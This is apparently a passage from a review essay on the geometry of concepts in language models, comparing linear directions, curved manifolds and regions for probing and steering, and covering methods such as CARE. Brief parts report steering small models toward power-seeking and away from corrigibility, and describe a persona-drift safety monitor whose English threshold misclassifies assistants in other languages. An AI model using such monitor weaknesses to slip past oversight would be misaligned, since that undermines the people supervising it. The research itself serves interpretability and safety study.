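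| Task | Correlation with output distances (along curve / straight) | Departure from natural outputs (along curve / straight) | Match to activation curve, R² (recovered path / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

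On average, outputs along the straight path were 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those along the curved path. The backward search's result is more surprising, because the search could use any activations within 32 dimensions and still found ones closer to the curve than to the straight line.

The method extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk across it. The activations formed a curved sheet, and moving along one of its two coordinates changed the predicted row but not the column. The model cannot have learned this layout in training, since the layout exists only in the prompt. They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Its activations for different positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself. Straight-line distances between activations therefore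 had almost no relation to distances between outputs (a correlation of 0.06), while distances measured along the curve had a correlation of 0.99.

These results are strong evidence that the representations are curved, but weaker evidence that steering needs to follow the curve. The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so adding the straight vector is enough to turn "Monday" into "Thursday". The curve does better at the intermediate points, partly because it is built to pass through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, where natural outputs are expected. In every language task, the output is also the concept itself, and the order of the concepts is known beforehand. Nobody knows which points a curve should join for refusal or sycophancy, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

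### A push that changes two things at once

Curvature can also matter at the point where a push on a model's activations ends. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so its activations must hold an estimate of both the mean and the standard deviation. The activations traced one smooth curve when Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700, and another when they varied the standard deviation.

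They then subtracted the mean activation for lists centred on 300 from the mean activation for lists centred on 700, and added half of the difference to activations for 300. If the mean had its own direction, the model should predict numbers around 500 with the same spread as before. The mean of the predictions reached 500, but their spread grew well beyond 100. When they moved the activations along a spline through the centroids instead, the spread stayed much closer to its target.

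Adding the difference in means did raise the mean, so it meets the requirement that adding a direction change the model's behavior, but the linear equation also requires the spread to stay the same. The wide spread may still be a state the model enters naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 halfway through, the model's estimate of the mean moved quickly, while the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. Steering to a point halfway between the two centroids may partly reproduce this uncertainty, though they did not test that.

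They also tested whether the mean could be read from a single direction. A set of nine probes, one for each mean, told the means apart with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 got steadily worse at distinguishing pairs of means further from those two. That decline alone doesn't establish curvature. Even if the mean ran along a straight line, a probe with its threshold between 300 and 350 would put both 400 and 450 on the high side. The probes' directions also turned as the mean changed, which is better evidence because the angle between two directions doesn't depend on a threshold.

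Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with the probes. A single direction built from the probes for 300 and 700 widened the spread, as the difference in means had. A path that followed the whole family of probes kept the spread steady only between 300 and about 500, so accounting for the curve was not enough to steer reliably along all of it.

### Behaviours with no known order

For a trait such as power-seeking there is no list of ordered values to fit a spline through. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to learn the curvature from examples that do and do not show the trait. Their method has four steps:

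1. Describe each activation by a small set of new coordinates, built from products of its entries as well as from the entries themselves. A curve can become straight in such coordinates. The parabola y = x², for instance, is a straight-line relation between y and the product x·x.
2. Take the difference between the two groups' means in the new coordinates.
3. Move the current activation along that difference and convert the result back into an ordinary activation, which is possible only approximately.
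4. Add back the part of the original activation that the new coordinates could not express.

The step is the same everywhere in the new coordinates, but the corresponding vector in activation space depends on where the step starts. Linear steering is the special case with no products.

Raval and colleagues compared this method with linear steering along the difference in means, on eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four of the traits, they measured how much steering raised the probability of a matching answer to a two-way choice. For the other four, a judge model scored open-ended responses out of 100. The curved method did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. In Llama, it raised the probability of power-seeking choices by 47 percentage points, against 16 for linear steering. In Phi, it raised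 the probability of corrigible choices (those that accept correction by humans) by 93 points, against 2. But linear steering did much better for two traits in Llama, gaining 55 points against 28 for humour and 86 against 26 for rudeness.

Curvature alone does not easily explain this pattern. In Phi, linear steering barely changed any of the two-way choices but raised the judge's scores by 61 to 90 points. The choice of test therefore seems to matter at least as much as the shape of the activations.

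The direct measure of curvature also has a weakness. It uses networks trained to compress activations to a few coordinates, and compares the shortest path between two activations, under a learned measure of distance, with the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. The ratio of the first to the second was often well above 1, but a compression that shrinks all distances equally would also give a ratio above 1 on a flat surface. The variation in the ratio from pair to pair is better evidence of curvature than its size. However, this variation could also arise because the distance measure is designed to lengthen paths where the networks disagree with each other.

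One of their analyses suggests that concepts are regions rather than curves. They divided the activations for uncorrigible answers into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors fell into groups well away from the single vector computed from all the data, which looks like a compromise between them. But they ran this analysis on corrigibility in Llama, the one two-way choice where linear steering did better (21 points against 17). A single vector can apparently work reasonably well even when directions differ between clusters.

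### Seven states on a ring

A spline through the seven weekday points gives a continuous curve whether or not the model uses the stretches between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses them. They built the weekday curve in the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered at layer 2 and used sentences that do not ask for a weekday as the answer, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". As they moved the activation round the ring at constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

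Gupta and colleagues confirmed this with Jacobians, which measure how much a small change at layer 2 alters layer 28. They computed these at many points on and around the ring. Sensitivity dipped at each of the seven days, and the dips extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that networks respond weakly to small changes near activations that real text produces, so they take the dips to be states that real text produces and the arcs between them to be empty.

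Engels and colleagues had suggested that the arcs between days on the ring represent the time of day, because a phrase such as "late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave 22 clock times on each of the seven days. The activation did shift, but never by more than 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Adding "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size. Almost all of the variation due to clock time (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the model's prediction of the hour a train would depart. Pushing it the same distance along the off-ring part of the difference between late and early activations changed the prediction by one or two hours.

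Sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly changed how far out along a spoke the activation lay. They did not place it on the arc between the two days either. In a large sample of web text, the activations formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

This changes how to interpret the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, with prompts that call for a weekday. In that setup, blending two activations can blend two probabilities without the model having any concept of "halfway from Monday to Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues, whose main results come from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, also found a smoother response when they steered at layer 28. The step pattern also appears in Mistral 7B, and in GPT-2 XL mostly for movement along the ring.

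Weekdays may be a poor model for curves in general, because language has only seven words for them and none for points in between. The mean of a list of numbers has intermediate values, and Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for means on either side. So the curved view looks sound for continuous quantities, while weekdays are better described as separate regions arranged in a ring.

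### Regions with their own directions

A region model makes that description general. *From Directions to Regions* divides the activation space of a model into thousands of neighbourhoods using a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical method from the 1990s. It describes an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

The vector μₖ is the centre of the region. The matrix Wₖ has a few columns, ten in the main experiments, which are the directions in which the region's activations mostly vary. The list z gives how far x lies along each column, and ε is noise that is independent for each entry. The activations in a region form an elongated cloud with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the variances of the noise and is the same for all regions.

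Assigning an activation to a region takes account of the cloud's shape as well as its centre. The probability that x belongs to region k is

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where N is the density of the cloud at x and πₖ is the overall share of activations in that region. Suppose two equally common regions have centres (0, 0) and (5, 3), and both clouds have variance 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The point (5, 0) is 5 units from the first centre and only 3 from the second. But the first cloud stretches towards it and the second doesn't, so the formula gives the first region a probability of 96 per cent.

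The individual columns of Wₖ have no fixed meaning, because the model of the data depends on Wₖ only through the product WₖWₖᵀ. Columns (3, 0) and (0, 1) give variances of 9 and 1 along the two axes. So do columns (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71), which point in different directions. No amount of data could favour one pair over the other. The data does determine the span of Wₖ, the flat subspace its columns generate together. In this model, the meaningful unit is therefore a region plus a subspace, and a single column reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

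The researchers trained twelve such models, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Each training run used 100 million activations from a large text collection. They placed the initial centres by clustering a sample of 4 million activations, then adjusted the centres, columns, noise and shares together to maximise the probability of the training activations.

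Some of the resulting regions are narrow. One in Llama contains uses of the word "National", and its directions distinguish between historic registers, sports leagues and committees. Others are broad, such as a region for genres of fiction with separate directions for fantasy, television and detective stories. These directions are single columns, so the columns found in training can be readable in practice even though the theory gives them no special status. In Gemma, the models with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones, but in Llama most regions stayed broad even with 32,000 of them. A concept like emotion covers several neighbouring regions, such as those for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions that the researchers checked, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

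One region and ten coordinates describe an activation about as accurately as a sparse autoencoder does. With 32,000 regions, the region model had lower reconstruction error in two of the four layers, and the autoencoder had lower error in the other two. This is good evidence that activations cluster and vary in few dimensions within each cluster. It doesn't yet show that the language model's later layers treat the regions differently.

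### How regions compare with directions in use

The researchers tested this on a localisation benchmark, which measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries one piece of information. If it can, swapping that part between two prompts should change the answer accordingly. For a city's continent, language and country, regions scored 4 to 14 points higher than sparse autoencoders. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, regions scored 80 in Gemma and 71 in Llama, while sparse autoencoders scored 65 and 66. The best supervised method scored 92 in both models.

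The comparison with autoencoders overstates the support for the region view, because autoencoders were not the strongest global method. On the city facts, a single factor analyser, which has one centre and one set of directions for all activations, did as well as the mixture, so those tasks do not support regions in particular. On multiple choice the single analyser scored only 35 per cent in each model, which the researchers take as evidence that locality matters. But principal component analysis, which is also global, scored 78 per cent in Gemma and 74 per cent in Llama, close to the mixture in one model and better in the other. The single analyser may have failed because it had too few directions rather than because its directions were global.

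Steering gives the region view better support. The researchers moved the activation x part of the way to a region's centre μ, replacing it with (1 − α)x + αμ, instead of adding a vector. They started every text with "I think that", tried 15 steering strengths, and had a judge model score the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the region's theme. The median score for region centres was roughly double that for sparse autoencoder directions in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Region centres also beat the difference in means in most settings, but did worse than prompting and a supervised method.

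The most relevant comparison for the question of directions came from a side experiment in Gemma. Adding a region's centre to activations, as if it were a direction, gave an average score of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for moving activations towards it. Directions from autoencoders scored slightly higher when added (0.20) than when activations were moved towards them (0.18). So a region's centre seems to work as a point to move activations towards, and the change needed to reach it depends on where the activation starts.

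The gain may be smaller than it appears. Each method steered towards its own concepts, and the themes of whole regions may be easier to express than the labels of dictionary features. The researchers also picked those features at random instead of selecting them by their effect on the output, which Arad and colleagues found very helpful. The test used only one opening phrase, "I think that", so it doesn't show whether a centre works in other contexts. Moving halfway to a centre also erases half of what the activation held about the preceding text, which is harmless after that phrase but might not be in the middle of a conversation.

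### Curves inside flat subspaces

Defenders of the linear view can reasonably reply that the circle lies in a plane, and a plane is as linear as a line. Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a small linear subspace, and call them non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. On this reading, the hypothesis needs only a small amendment, replacing directions with subspaces.

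The circle also leaves room for some global directions. On the toy circle, the direction (1, 0) correctly identifies Monday, because Monday's projection is 1.00 and no other day's exceeds 0.62. Adding it moves every other day round towards Monday. "Later in the week" has no such direction, because moving one day later means rotating the plane by 51°. The same rotation works for every day, but it is a matrix operation that adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce. Whether weekdays count against global directions therefore depends on the concept.

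A dictionary of fixed directions can also represent a curve piece by piece. The strengths in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, so two perpendicular directions can represent only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. Seven directions, one for each day of the week, can represent the whole circle, with any point between Monday and Tuesday a weighted sum of those two days' directions. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. In the alternative, which they call capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the subspace, and all of them are active along the whole curve. They prove that an ideal encoder will capture a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if k dictionary directions span that subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and no two dictionary directions have a cosine above about 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, this limit is about one third.

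They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and looked at manifolds for days, years, colours, temperature and other concepts. None achieved capture. The autoencoders needed far more directions than the subspaces have dimensions, and many of the directions overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of the two solutions dilution. Most directions responded to one stretch of a curve, and the response rose to a peak and then fell. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Claude's features for character counts, and likened these features to the cells in an animal's brain that respond to particular places. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found hill-shaped responses in open models, and reported that automatic labels for the features often missed their role in counting.

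A sum of fixed vectors can reproduce any of these curves, so the linear view still holds as a description of activations. But the individual vectors in a tiling need not be concepts that apply everywhere. For example, a feature that peaks at 40 characters cannot be used to read or raise the count at 70. Some tiles are less local. On the curve for years, some directions respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, while others represent the decade.

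Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains several known failures of sparse autoencoders, including weak steering, because steering along a single tile's direction moves the activation off the curve. This is plausible, but they did not test it by steering with tiles. They also tested ways to find which tiles belong together, using nine features from the manifolds for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity, the method Engels and colleagues used, failed to group the features correctly, but a model of which features are active together or exclude each other succeeded. Neighbouring tiles need not point in similar directions, so a search by cosine similarity will miss some curved features, and nobody yet knows how many there are. Bhalla and colleagues say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and "partly hope".

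The general sum of manifolds requires each concept's contribution to stay the same whatever the values of the others. Sarfati and colleagues checked this by adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread, both measured from a common starting point. The result did not match the activations the model produced when the mean and spread had both changed. For these two quantities, replacing lines with curves is not enough, because the curve for the mean depends on the spread.

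Weekdays behave more simply in this respect. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts from web pages that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the preceding text shifted all seven activations together, without rotating the ring they form. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is therefore much the same in every text, though it points the wrong way for getting from Thursday to Friday.

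## The case for a shared direction plus a part that depends on context

In the mixed view, a concept changes activations in a context of kind z by

Δ_z = s + r_z,

where s is the shared part and r_z the part specific to that kind. If every r_z is zero, this is the linear view again. If s is zero, only local directions are left. The view therefore says little until someone measures the two parts, and Karlekar and colleagues built their method, CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction), to separate them.

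### Two reasons a direction fails to transfer

A direction can fail in a new context because it tracks something that merely accompanied the concept in the training data. Suppose most plural subjects in the training sentences have a relative clause, as in "The boys that the teacher sees", and most singular ones don't. A probe for plurals can then score well by detecting relative clauses, but such a probe will fail on "The boys", which has none.

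The other possible reason is that the model encodes the concept itself differently in different contexts. Suppose harmfulness shifts activations by (1, 2) in plainly worded requests and by (1, −2) in role-play. The direction (1, 2), found on plain requests, scores a harmful role-play prompt lower than a harmless one, since 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3.

A standard way to guard against accidental correlations in statistics is to divide the data into several kinds of context, called environments, and look for one direction that predicts equally well in all of them. If clauses occur with plurals in one environment and with singulars in another, a direction that detects clauses will predict plurals badly in one of them, and statisticians would reject it.

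In the harmfulness example, the same search returns (1, 0). Harmfulness raises the score along this direction by 1 in both contexts, so it is a global direction for reading, but it ignores the second entry, which holds most of the signal. If each entry has noise with a standard deviation of 1, harmfulness shifts the projection onto (1, 0) by one standard deviation, compared with 2.2 along each context's own direction. If the two effects were (0, 2) and (0, −2), no invariant direction would exist.

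*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that the second problem is real. It compared steering vectors from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, and each vector's effect varied widely. If the training prompts caused the unreliability, changing them should have helped more, so the more likely cause is how the model represents the behaviour.

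### How CARE splits a direction

CARE needs examples with two labels, one for the concept and one for the environment. It works as follows:

1. Store the activation h of each prompt's last token at one layer, with its concept label y (0 or 1) and its environment z.
2. Take one vector w₀ for all environments and one vector w_z for each. Subtract from w_z its component along w₀, so that the remainder, the residual, is at right angles to w₀. Scale both to length 1 and call them u₀ and u_z.
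3. Compute two scores, a combined logit c = u₀·h + u_z·h + b and a shared logit s = u₀·h + b′, where b and b′ are constants.
4. Adjust all the vectors together to reduce the loss

L = λ₁ ℓ(c, y) + λ₂ ℓ(u_z·h, y) + λ₃ Ω.

Here ℓ is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, averaged over environments. The first term trains the two directions as a pair. The second term trains each residual to predict the label by itself, so that the residual doesn't become useless. The optional penalty Ω applies only to the shared logit. It can be the variance of the shared logit's loss across environments (V-REx), the gap between the worst environment's loss and the average (a variant of GroupDRO), or a measure of whether rescaling the logit would improve it in some environment (IRM).

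The gap penalty raised the shared direction's accuracy by about 5 points on average, while IRM lowered it by about 13. Tuning set λ₂ to zero in six of the ten final configurations, so the joint fit accounts for most of the improvement.

In the harmfulness example, the shared direction u₀ would be (1, 0) and the residuals would be (0, 1) and (0, −1). Someone who knows the context can use the combined logit. Harmfulness raises that logit by 3, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the shift is 2.1 standard deviations, nearly as good as with each context's own direction. Someone who doesn't know the context uses the shared logit.

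The residuals must be perpendicular to the shared vector, because otherwise any amount of that vector could move into them and the split would be arbitrary. Karlekar and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise and suitable loss weights, CARE recovers the true parts if the residuals are perpendicular to the shared part, equal to each other in length and longer than it. The proof also requires some weighted sum of the residuals, with weights adding up to 1, to be zero. In the example, (0, 2) and (0, −2) cancel. If both environments had the residual (0, 2), nothing would cancel, and the shared direction would wrongly come out as (1, 2).

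The design is older than its use on language models. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) splits a classifier into common and specific parts in a similar way, but discards the specific parts after training. CARE keeps them, because they may carry part of the concept.

### Reading when a training correlation breaks

Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on three concepts. For grammatical number, the environments were simple subjects and subjects with a relative clause. For harmful requests that a model should refuse, the environments were plain wording and adversarial wording, such as role-play or hypotheticals. For toxicity, the environments were the eight demographic groups the statements were about. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2B, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but did not test every model on every task.

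In the first two tasks, the environment predicted the label almost perfectly during training. For example, 95 per cent of singular subjects were simple and 95 per cent of plural ones had a clause. The test data had the same correlation, none, or the reverse, so a probe that detected only the environment would score about 95, 50 and 5 per cent respectively. For toxicity, 65 per cent of the training statements concerned LGBTQ people and 5 per cent concerned each of the other groups. The tests used the same mixture, equal shares, or 65 per cent for one of the other groups.

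The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three tests in that order, all at layer 10.

| Task and model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | One invariant direction (V-REx) | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 | 93.3 / 50.0 / 6.0 | 93.2 / 56.6 / 19.2 | 93.6 / 58.5 / 22.3 | 99.4 / 90.9 / 84.5 | 99.7 / 92.0 / 85.9 |
| Number, Ministral | 93.3 / 50.0 / 6.0 | 92.9 / 50.5 / 7.2 | 92.6 / 50.6 / 7.8 | 99.0 / 89.7 / 79.4 | 93.3 / 50.0 / 6.1 |
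| Refusal, Gemma | 94.7 / 69.3 / 44.0 | 94.5 / 70.8 / 46.5 | 94.5 / 71.1 / 47.0 | 91.0 / 86.8 / 81.5 | 96.7 / 70.4 / 43.4 |
| Toxicity, Ministral | 78.3 / 71.7 / 69.4 | 78.4 / 74.1 / 72.6 | 80.5 / 77.3 / 75.6 | 87.2 / 83.1 / 79.0 | 79.8 / 73.8 / 73.2 |

On grammatical number, the difference in means scores 93 per cent on the first test but behaves almost exactly like a clause detector. CARE's shared direction still predicts number when the correlation reverses, so these models have a direction for number that works across both sentence types. In Qwen, the shared direction for refusal did better than the alternatives but scored only 45 and 52 per cent on the reversed test at the two layers tried, which is no better than guessing.

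The invariant directions did badly at their intended task, but the two-environment tests gave the method little information to use. A clause detector is right 95 per cent of the time both among simple subjects and among subjects with a clause. Its loss is the same in both environments, so a penalty on unequal losses has no effect on it. The comparison would be fairer if the correlation were stronger in one environment than in the other.

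CARE's combined logit has a similar weakness. Using the context made the reading of grammatical number worse in Ministral, where the combined logit scored 93, 50 and 6 per cent, no better than a clause detector. This is probably because 95 per cent of the training examples in each environment have the same label. A residual can then score well by giving every example in its environment that label, and CARE uses the environment label to choose the residual.

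A version of CARE was the most accurate method in 28 of 30 comparisons. The count includes wins by either of CARE's two logits, but someone using the method would have to choose one beforehand. The test sets were also small, with 120 to 200 examples each.

### Acting with two directions

To test whether a direction controls grammatical number, Karlekar and colleagues replaced an activation's component along that direction with the component from a matching sentence of the other number. They then divided the probability of the original verb form by that of the other form, so a ratio below 1 means that the model now gives the other form a higher probability. For toxicity, they removed the component along the direction, added back a fixed amount, and compared the probabilities of paired toxic and benign statements.

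On these two tasks, a version of CARE had the lowest ratio in 11 of 21 comparisons, and the difference in means had the lowest in the other 10. CARE's clear advantage in reading therefore mostly disappears in acting. On the reversed test in GPT-2 at layer 10, the difference in means had a ratio of 0.31 and CARE's combined pair had a ratio of 3.71, even though the difference in means read number correctly only 6 per cent of the time.

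Part of the explanation is that swapping a component gives the same result for v and −v. A direction with singular and plural reversed can therefore pass this test, even though adding it would push the text toward the wrong grammatical number. The grammar results show that a direction carries information the model uses, but this isn't enough to show that the direction is global.

Adding the residual lowered the ratio in 19 of the 21 comparisons, which suggests that the context-specific part matters for intervening on the model even where it hurts reading the concept from activations. But the combined version changes the activation along two directions, so it also intervenes more strongly. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a baseline that fitted a shared direction first and residuals afterwards also changed two directions and gained much less.

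### Unseen contexts and a known answer

A shared direction should also work in environments absent from training. Karlekar and colleagues tested the toxicity directions on statements about five new groups, including Muslims and Native Americans. CARE's shared direction was the most accurate in 11 of 15 comparisons and had the highest average accuracy in all three settings.

They also applied the refusal directions to 400 prompts from another dataset, WildGuard. In Gemma, the shared direction classified 79.7 per cent correctly, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best alternative. In Qwen, its lead was only about 3 points. CARE's combined logit classified 64.7 per cent correctly in Gemma, so the residuals again did not improve classification.

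The true split between s and r_z is unknown for the real tasks, so Karlekar and colleagues built synthetic data with a known split. They added their own concept vectors to GPT-2 activations, which served as background noise. In one version all the signal was shared, and in another the environments had conflicting directions with nothing useful in common. Two versions fell between these, and in the harder one the environment-specific part partly opposed the shared part.

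They then gave each example the residual of the wrong environment and measured how much accuracy fell, which they call the swap cost. The swap cost was close to zero when all the signal was shared, small in the easier mixture, and large in the other two versions. With the right residuals, CARE scored 96 per cent on the conflicting environments, compared with 58 per cent for the best single direction. The two-stage baseline reached 93 per cent, so most of the gain comes from allowing a residual at all. The study shows that CARE can recover this structure when it exists. But the data were built as a sum of the two parts, so the study can't show that real concepts have the same structure.

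### The same relation in different formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split with another method. They prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, with examples of seven relations, such as a word and its antonym. The examples were open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions.

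They built two vectors for each relation by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For the first vector, they chose the heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when copied into a scrambled prompt. For the second, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation whatever the format. In every model, the two lists shared at most four of their top 20 heads.

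The first kind of vector was nearly at right angles to its counterpart from another format. It steered more strongly when the formats matched and often failed when they didn't. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to complete "salty" after a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. The antonym vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. The format-independent vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, depending on the format they came from.

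So the model has a shared representation of the relation, and adding it can change the answer. But the heads that matter most when the model answers by itself are mainly format-specific. A direction chosen for its strength in one format may therefore miss the shared part.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Language is a context that researchers can vary while keeping the meaning nearly constant. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) varied it to study the "Assistant Axis", a direction that distinguishes a model answering as itself from a model playing a role. They computed this direction in Qwen3-32B as the difference in means between ordinary answers and role-play, and repeated this in 31 languages with translations of the same 30 roles and 50 questions.

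The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Sampling noise is too small to explain this, since two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. The cosine was lower for languages with less text on the web, averaging 0.846 for the most common languages and 0.577 for the rarest. Chinese, one of the most common, was an exception at 0.621.

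If each axis were a common vector plus an unrelated residual in fixed proportions, the cosine between two axes would be the square of each one's cosine with the common vector. The axes for languages other than English and Chinese have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.785, so each would have a cosine of about 0.89 with the common vector. By this rough estimate, most of each axis would be shared, though less in rare languages.

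The common part also seems to account for most of the steering effect. Yoo and colleagues prompted the model in nine languages to play an amoral character. Steering it strongly towards the assistant cut the share of responses giving harmful help from 51 to 23 per cent. Using the language's own axis instead of the English one changed the result by only about 2 points at the strengths where the gap was statistically clear.

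The English axis does much worse at reading with a fixed threshold. One safety method keeps a model's projection on the axis above a floor set from English data. The average projection of ordinary answers was above this floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages. A monitor using the English threshold could misclassify a normal assistant in Thai as one that had drifted into a role. The axis keeps much of its effect across languages but does not meet the requirement that one threshold work in all contexts.

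Much of the cross-language pattern also appears in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The pattern persisted when Yoo and colleagues dropped the filter that had left fewer role-play examples for rare languages. But the way the model splits rare languages into many short tokens explains some of the difference in direction. No native speakers checked the translations, either. Other concepts may vary less across languages. Yoo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that refusal directions are roughly parallel across 14 languages.

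### A steering method without a fixed direction

If the context-specific part matters, a method that can change activations differently in each context should depart from the difference in means. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained small additions to a model's attention weights that take a written description of a concept and steer the model towards it. The resulting displacement d(x, c) depends on both the instruction x and the concept c.

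They averaged the displacement over instructions for each of 150 concepts in six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, then computed the cosine between this average and the difference in means. The two agreed best for concepts that change a whole response, such as its language or format, and least for concepts involving discourse and argument, such as contrasting two viewpoints.

This fits the mixed view, but averaging over instructions removes the variation that would test it. Displacements of (1, 1) in one context and (1, −1) in another average to (1, 0), which matches a fixed direction of (1, 0) perfectly although neither displacement does. A displacement of (0, 1) in every context has a cosine of 0 with that direction, even though it doesn't vary. Jafari and colleagues warn that a low cosine does not rule out some other fixed direction. Comparing the displacements with each other before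 averaging would be more informative.

### Who names the environments

The main objection to the mixed view is that the split depends on which environments the researcher compares. Suppose the second entry of the harmfulness effect varies with wording, as before, and a third entry is 1 in English and −1 in French. Comparing plain requests with role-play in English gives the shared direction (1, 0, 1), which doesn't respond to harmfulness in French. Comparing English with French using only plain requests gives (1, 2, 0), which has the wrong sign for harmfulness in role-play. The researcher finds (1, 0, 0) only by varying both wording and language.

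The data alone don't determine the choice. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning invariant features from data not already divided into environments requires added assumptions or other information.

Karlekar and colleagues offer a partial answer. They flipped half of the environment labels in the grammar task at random, and the residuals in Ministral changed almost completely, with a cosine of 0.24 to the originals. The shared direction kept a cosine of 0.87, and its accuracy on the reversed test fell from 78 to 75 per cent. In GPT-2, its accuracy rose from 84 to 88 per cent.

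They take this as a sign that the shared direction is stable, and it does suggest that CARE tolerates labelling errors. But once half the labels are flipped, the labels carry no information about sentence type, so there are no real environments for a direction to be shared across. Logistic regression scored only 7 and 19 per cent on the same test. Most of CARE's advantage here must therefore come from something other than the labels, perhaps from fixing the length of the vectors or from letting a second direction absorb the clause signal. That makes it less certain that u₀ is the part common to the named environments.

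Random labels also differ from another sensible way of dividing the data. The new demographic groups and the WildGuard prompts come closer to testing such a division, but they vary in target group and wording, just as the training environments do. A harder test would be to fit the shared direction for harmful requests on plain and adversarial English prompts, then apply it to Swahili prompts with the same threshold.

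## Whether directions found at one prompt work on other prompts

CARE and the difference in means both need labelled examples, and the choice of examples influences the contexts in which the direction is likely to work. Other methods use no labels and search for a direction using only one prompt or a few. If a direction found this way changes the model's behaviour in the same way on other prompts, the reason is probably something in the model itself, because the search used no information about those prompts. This argument is weaker when researchers test many candidate directions on other prompts and keep the best one, as several of the studies below did.

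### Variation among sampled answers

A model that answers the same prompt 30 times usually writes 30 different answers. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked for directions of style in these differences. They used four small open models and 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a silent, ancient library. For each prompt, the method has four steps:

1. Sample 30 answers with a fairly high setting for randomness.
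2. Run the model on each answer and average the activations in the second-to-last layer over the answer's tokens. This gives 30 vectors.
3. Apply principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which the 30 vectors vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Keep these two.
4. Steer the model both ways along each direction, and have a second model name the difference between the resulting texts in one word, such as "formality".

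Eight annotators listed the style controls they would like for each prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, 73 per cent of the directions had a label that matched one of these requests. The matching was loose enough to count "sarcasm" and "cynicism" as the same. In one run where 62.5 per cent of labels matched by this standard, only 25 per cent matched exactly. When the same analysis used numerical summaries of the answers' text instead of the model's activations, 38 per cent matched, so the activations add information. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat only 35 per cent matched, because its main directions mostly tracked formatting.

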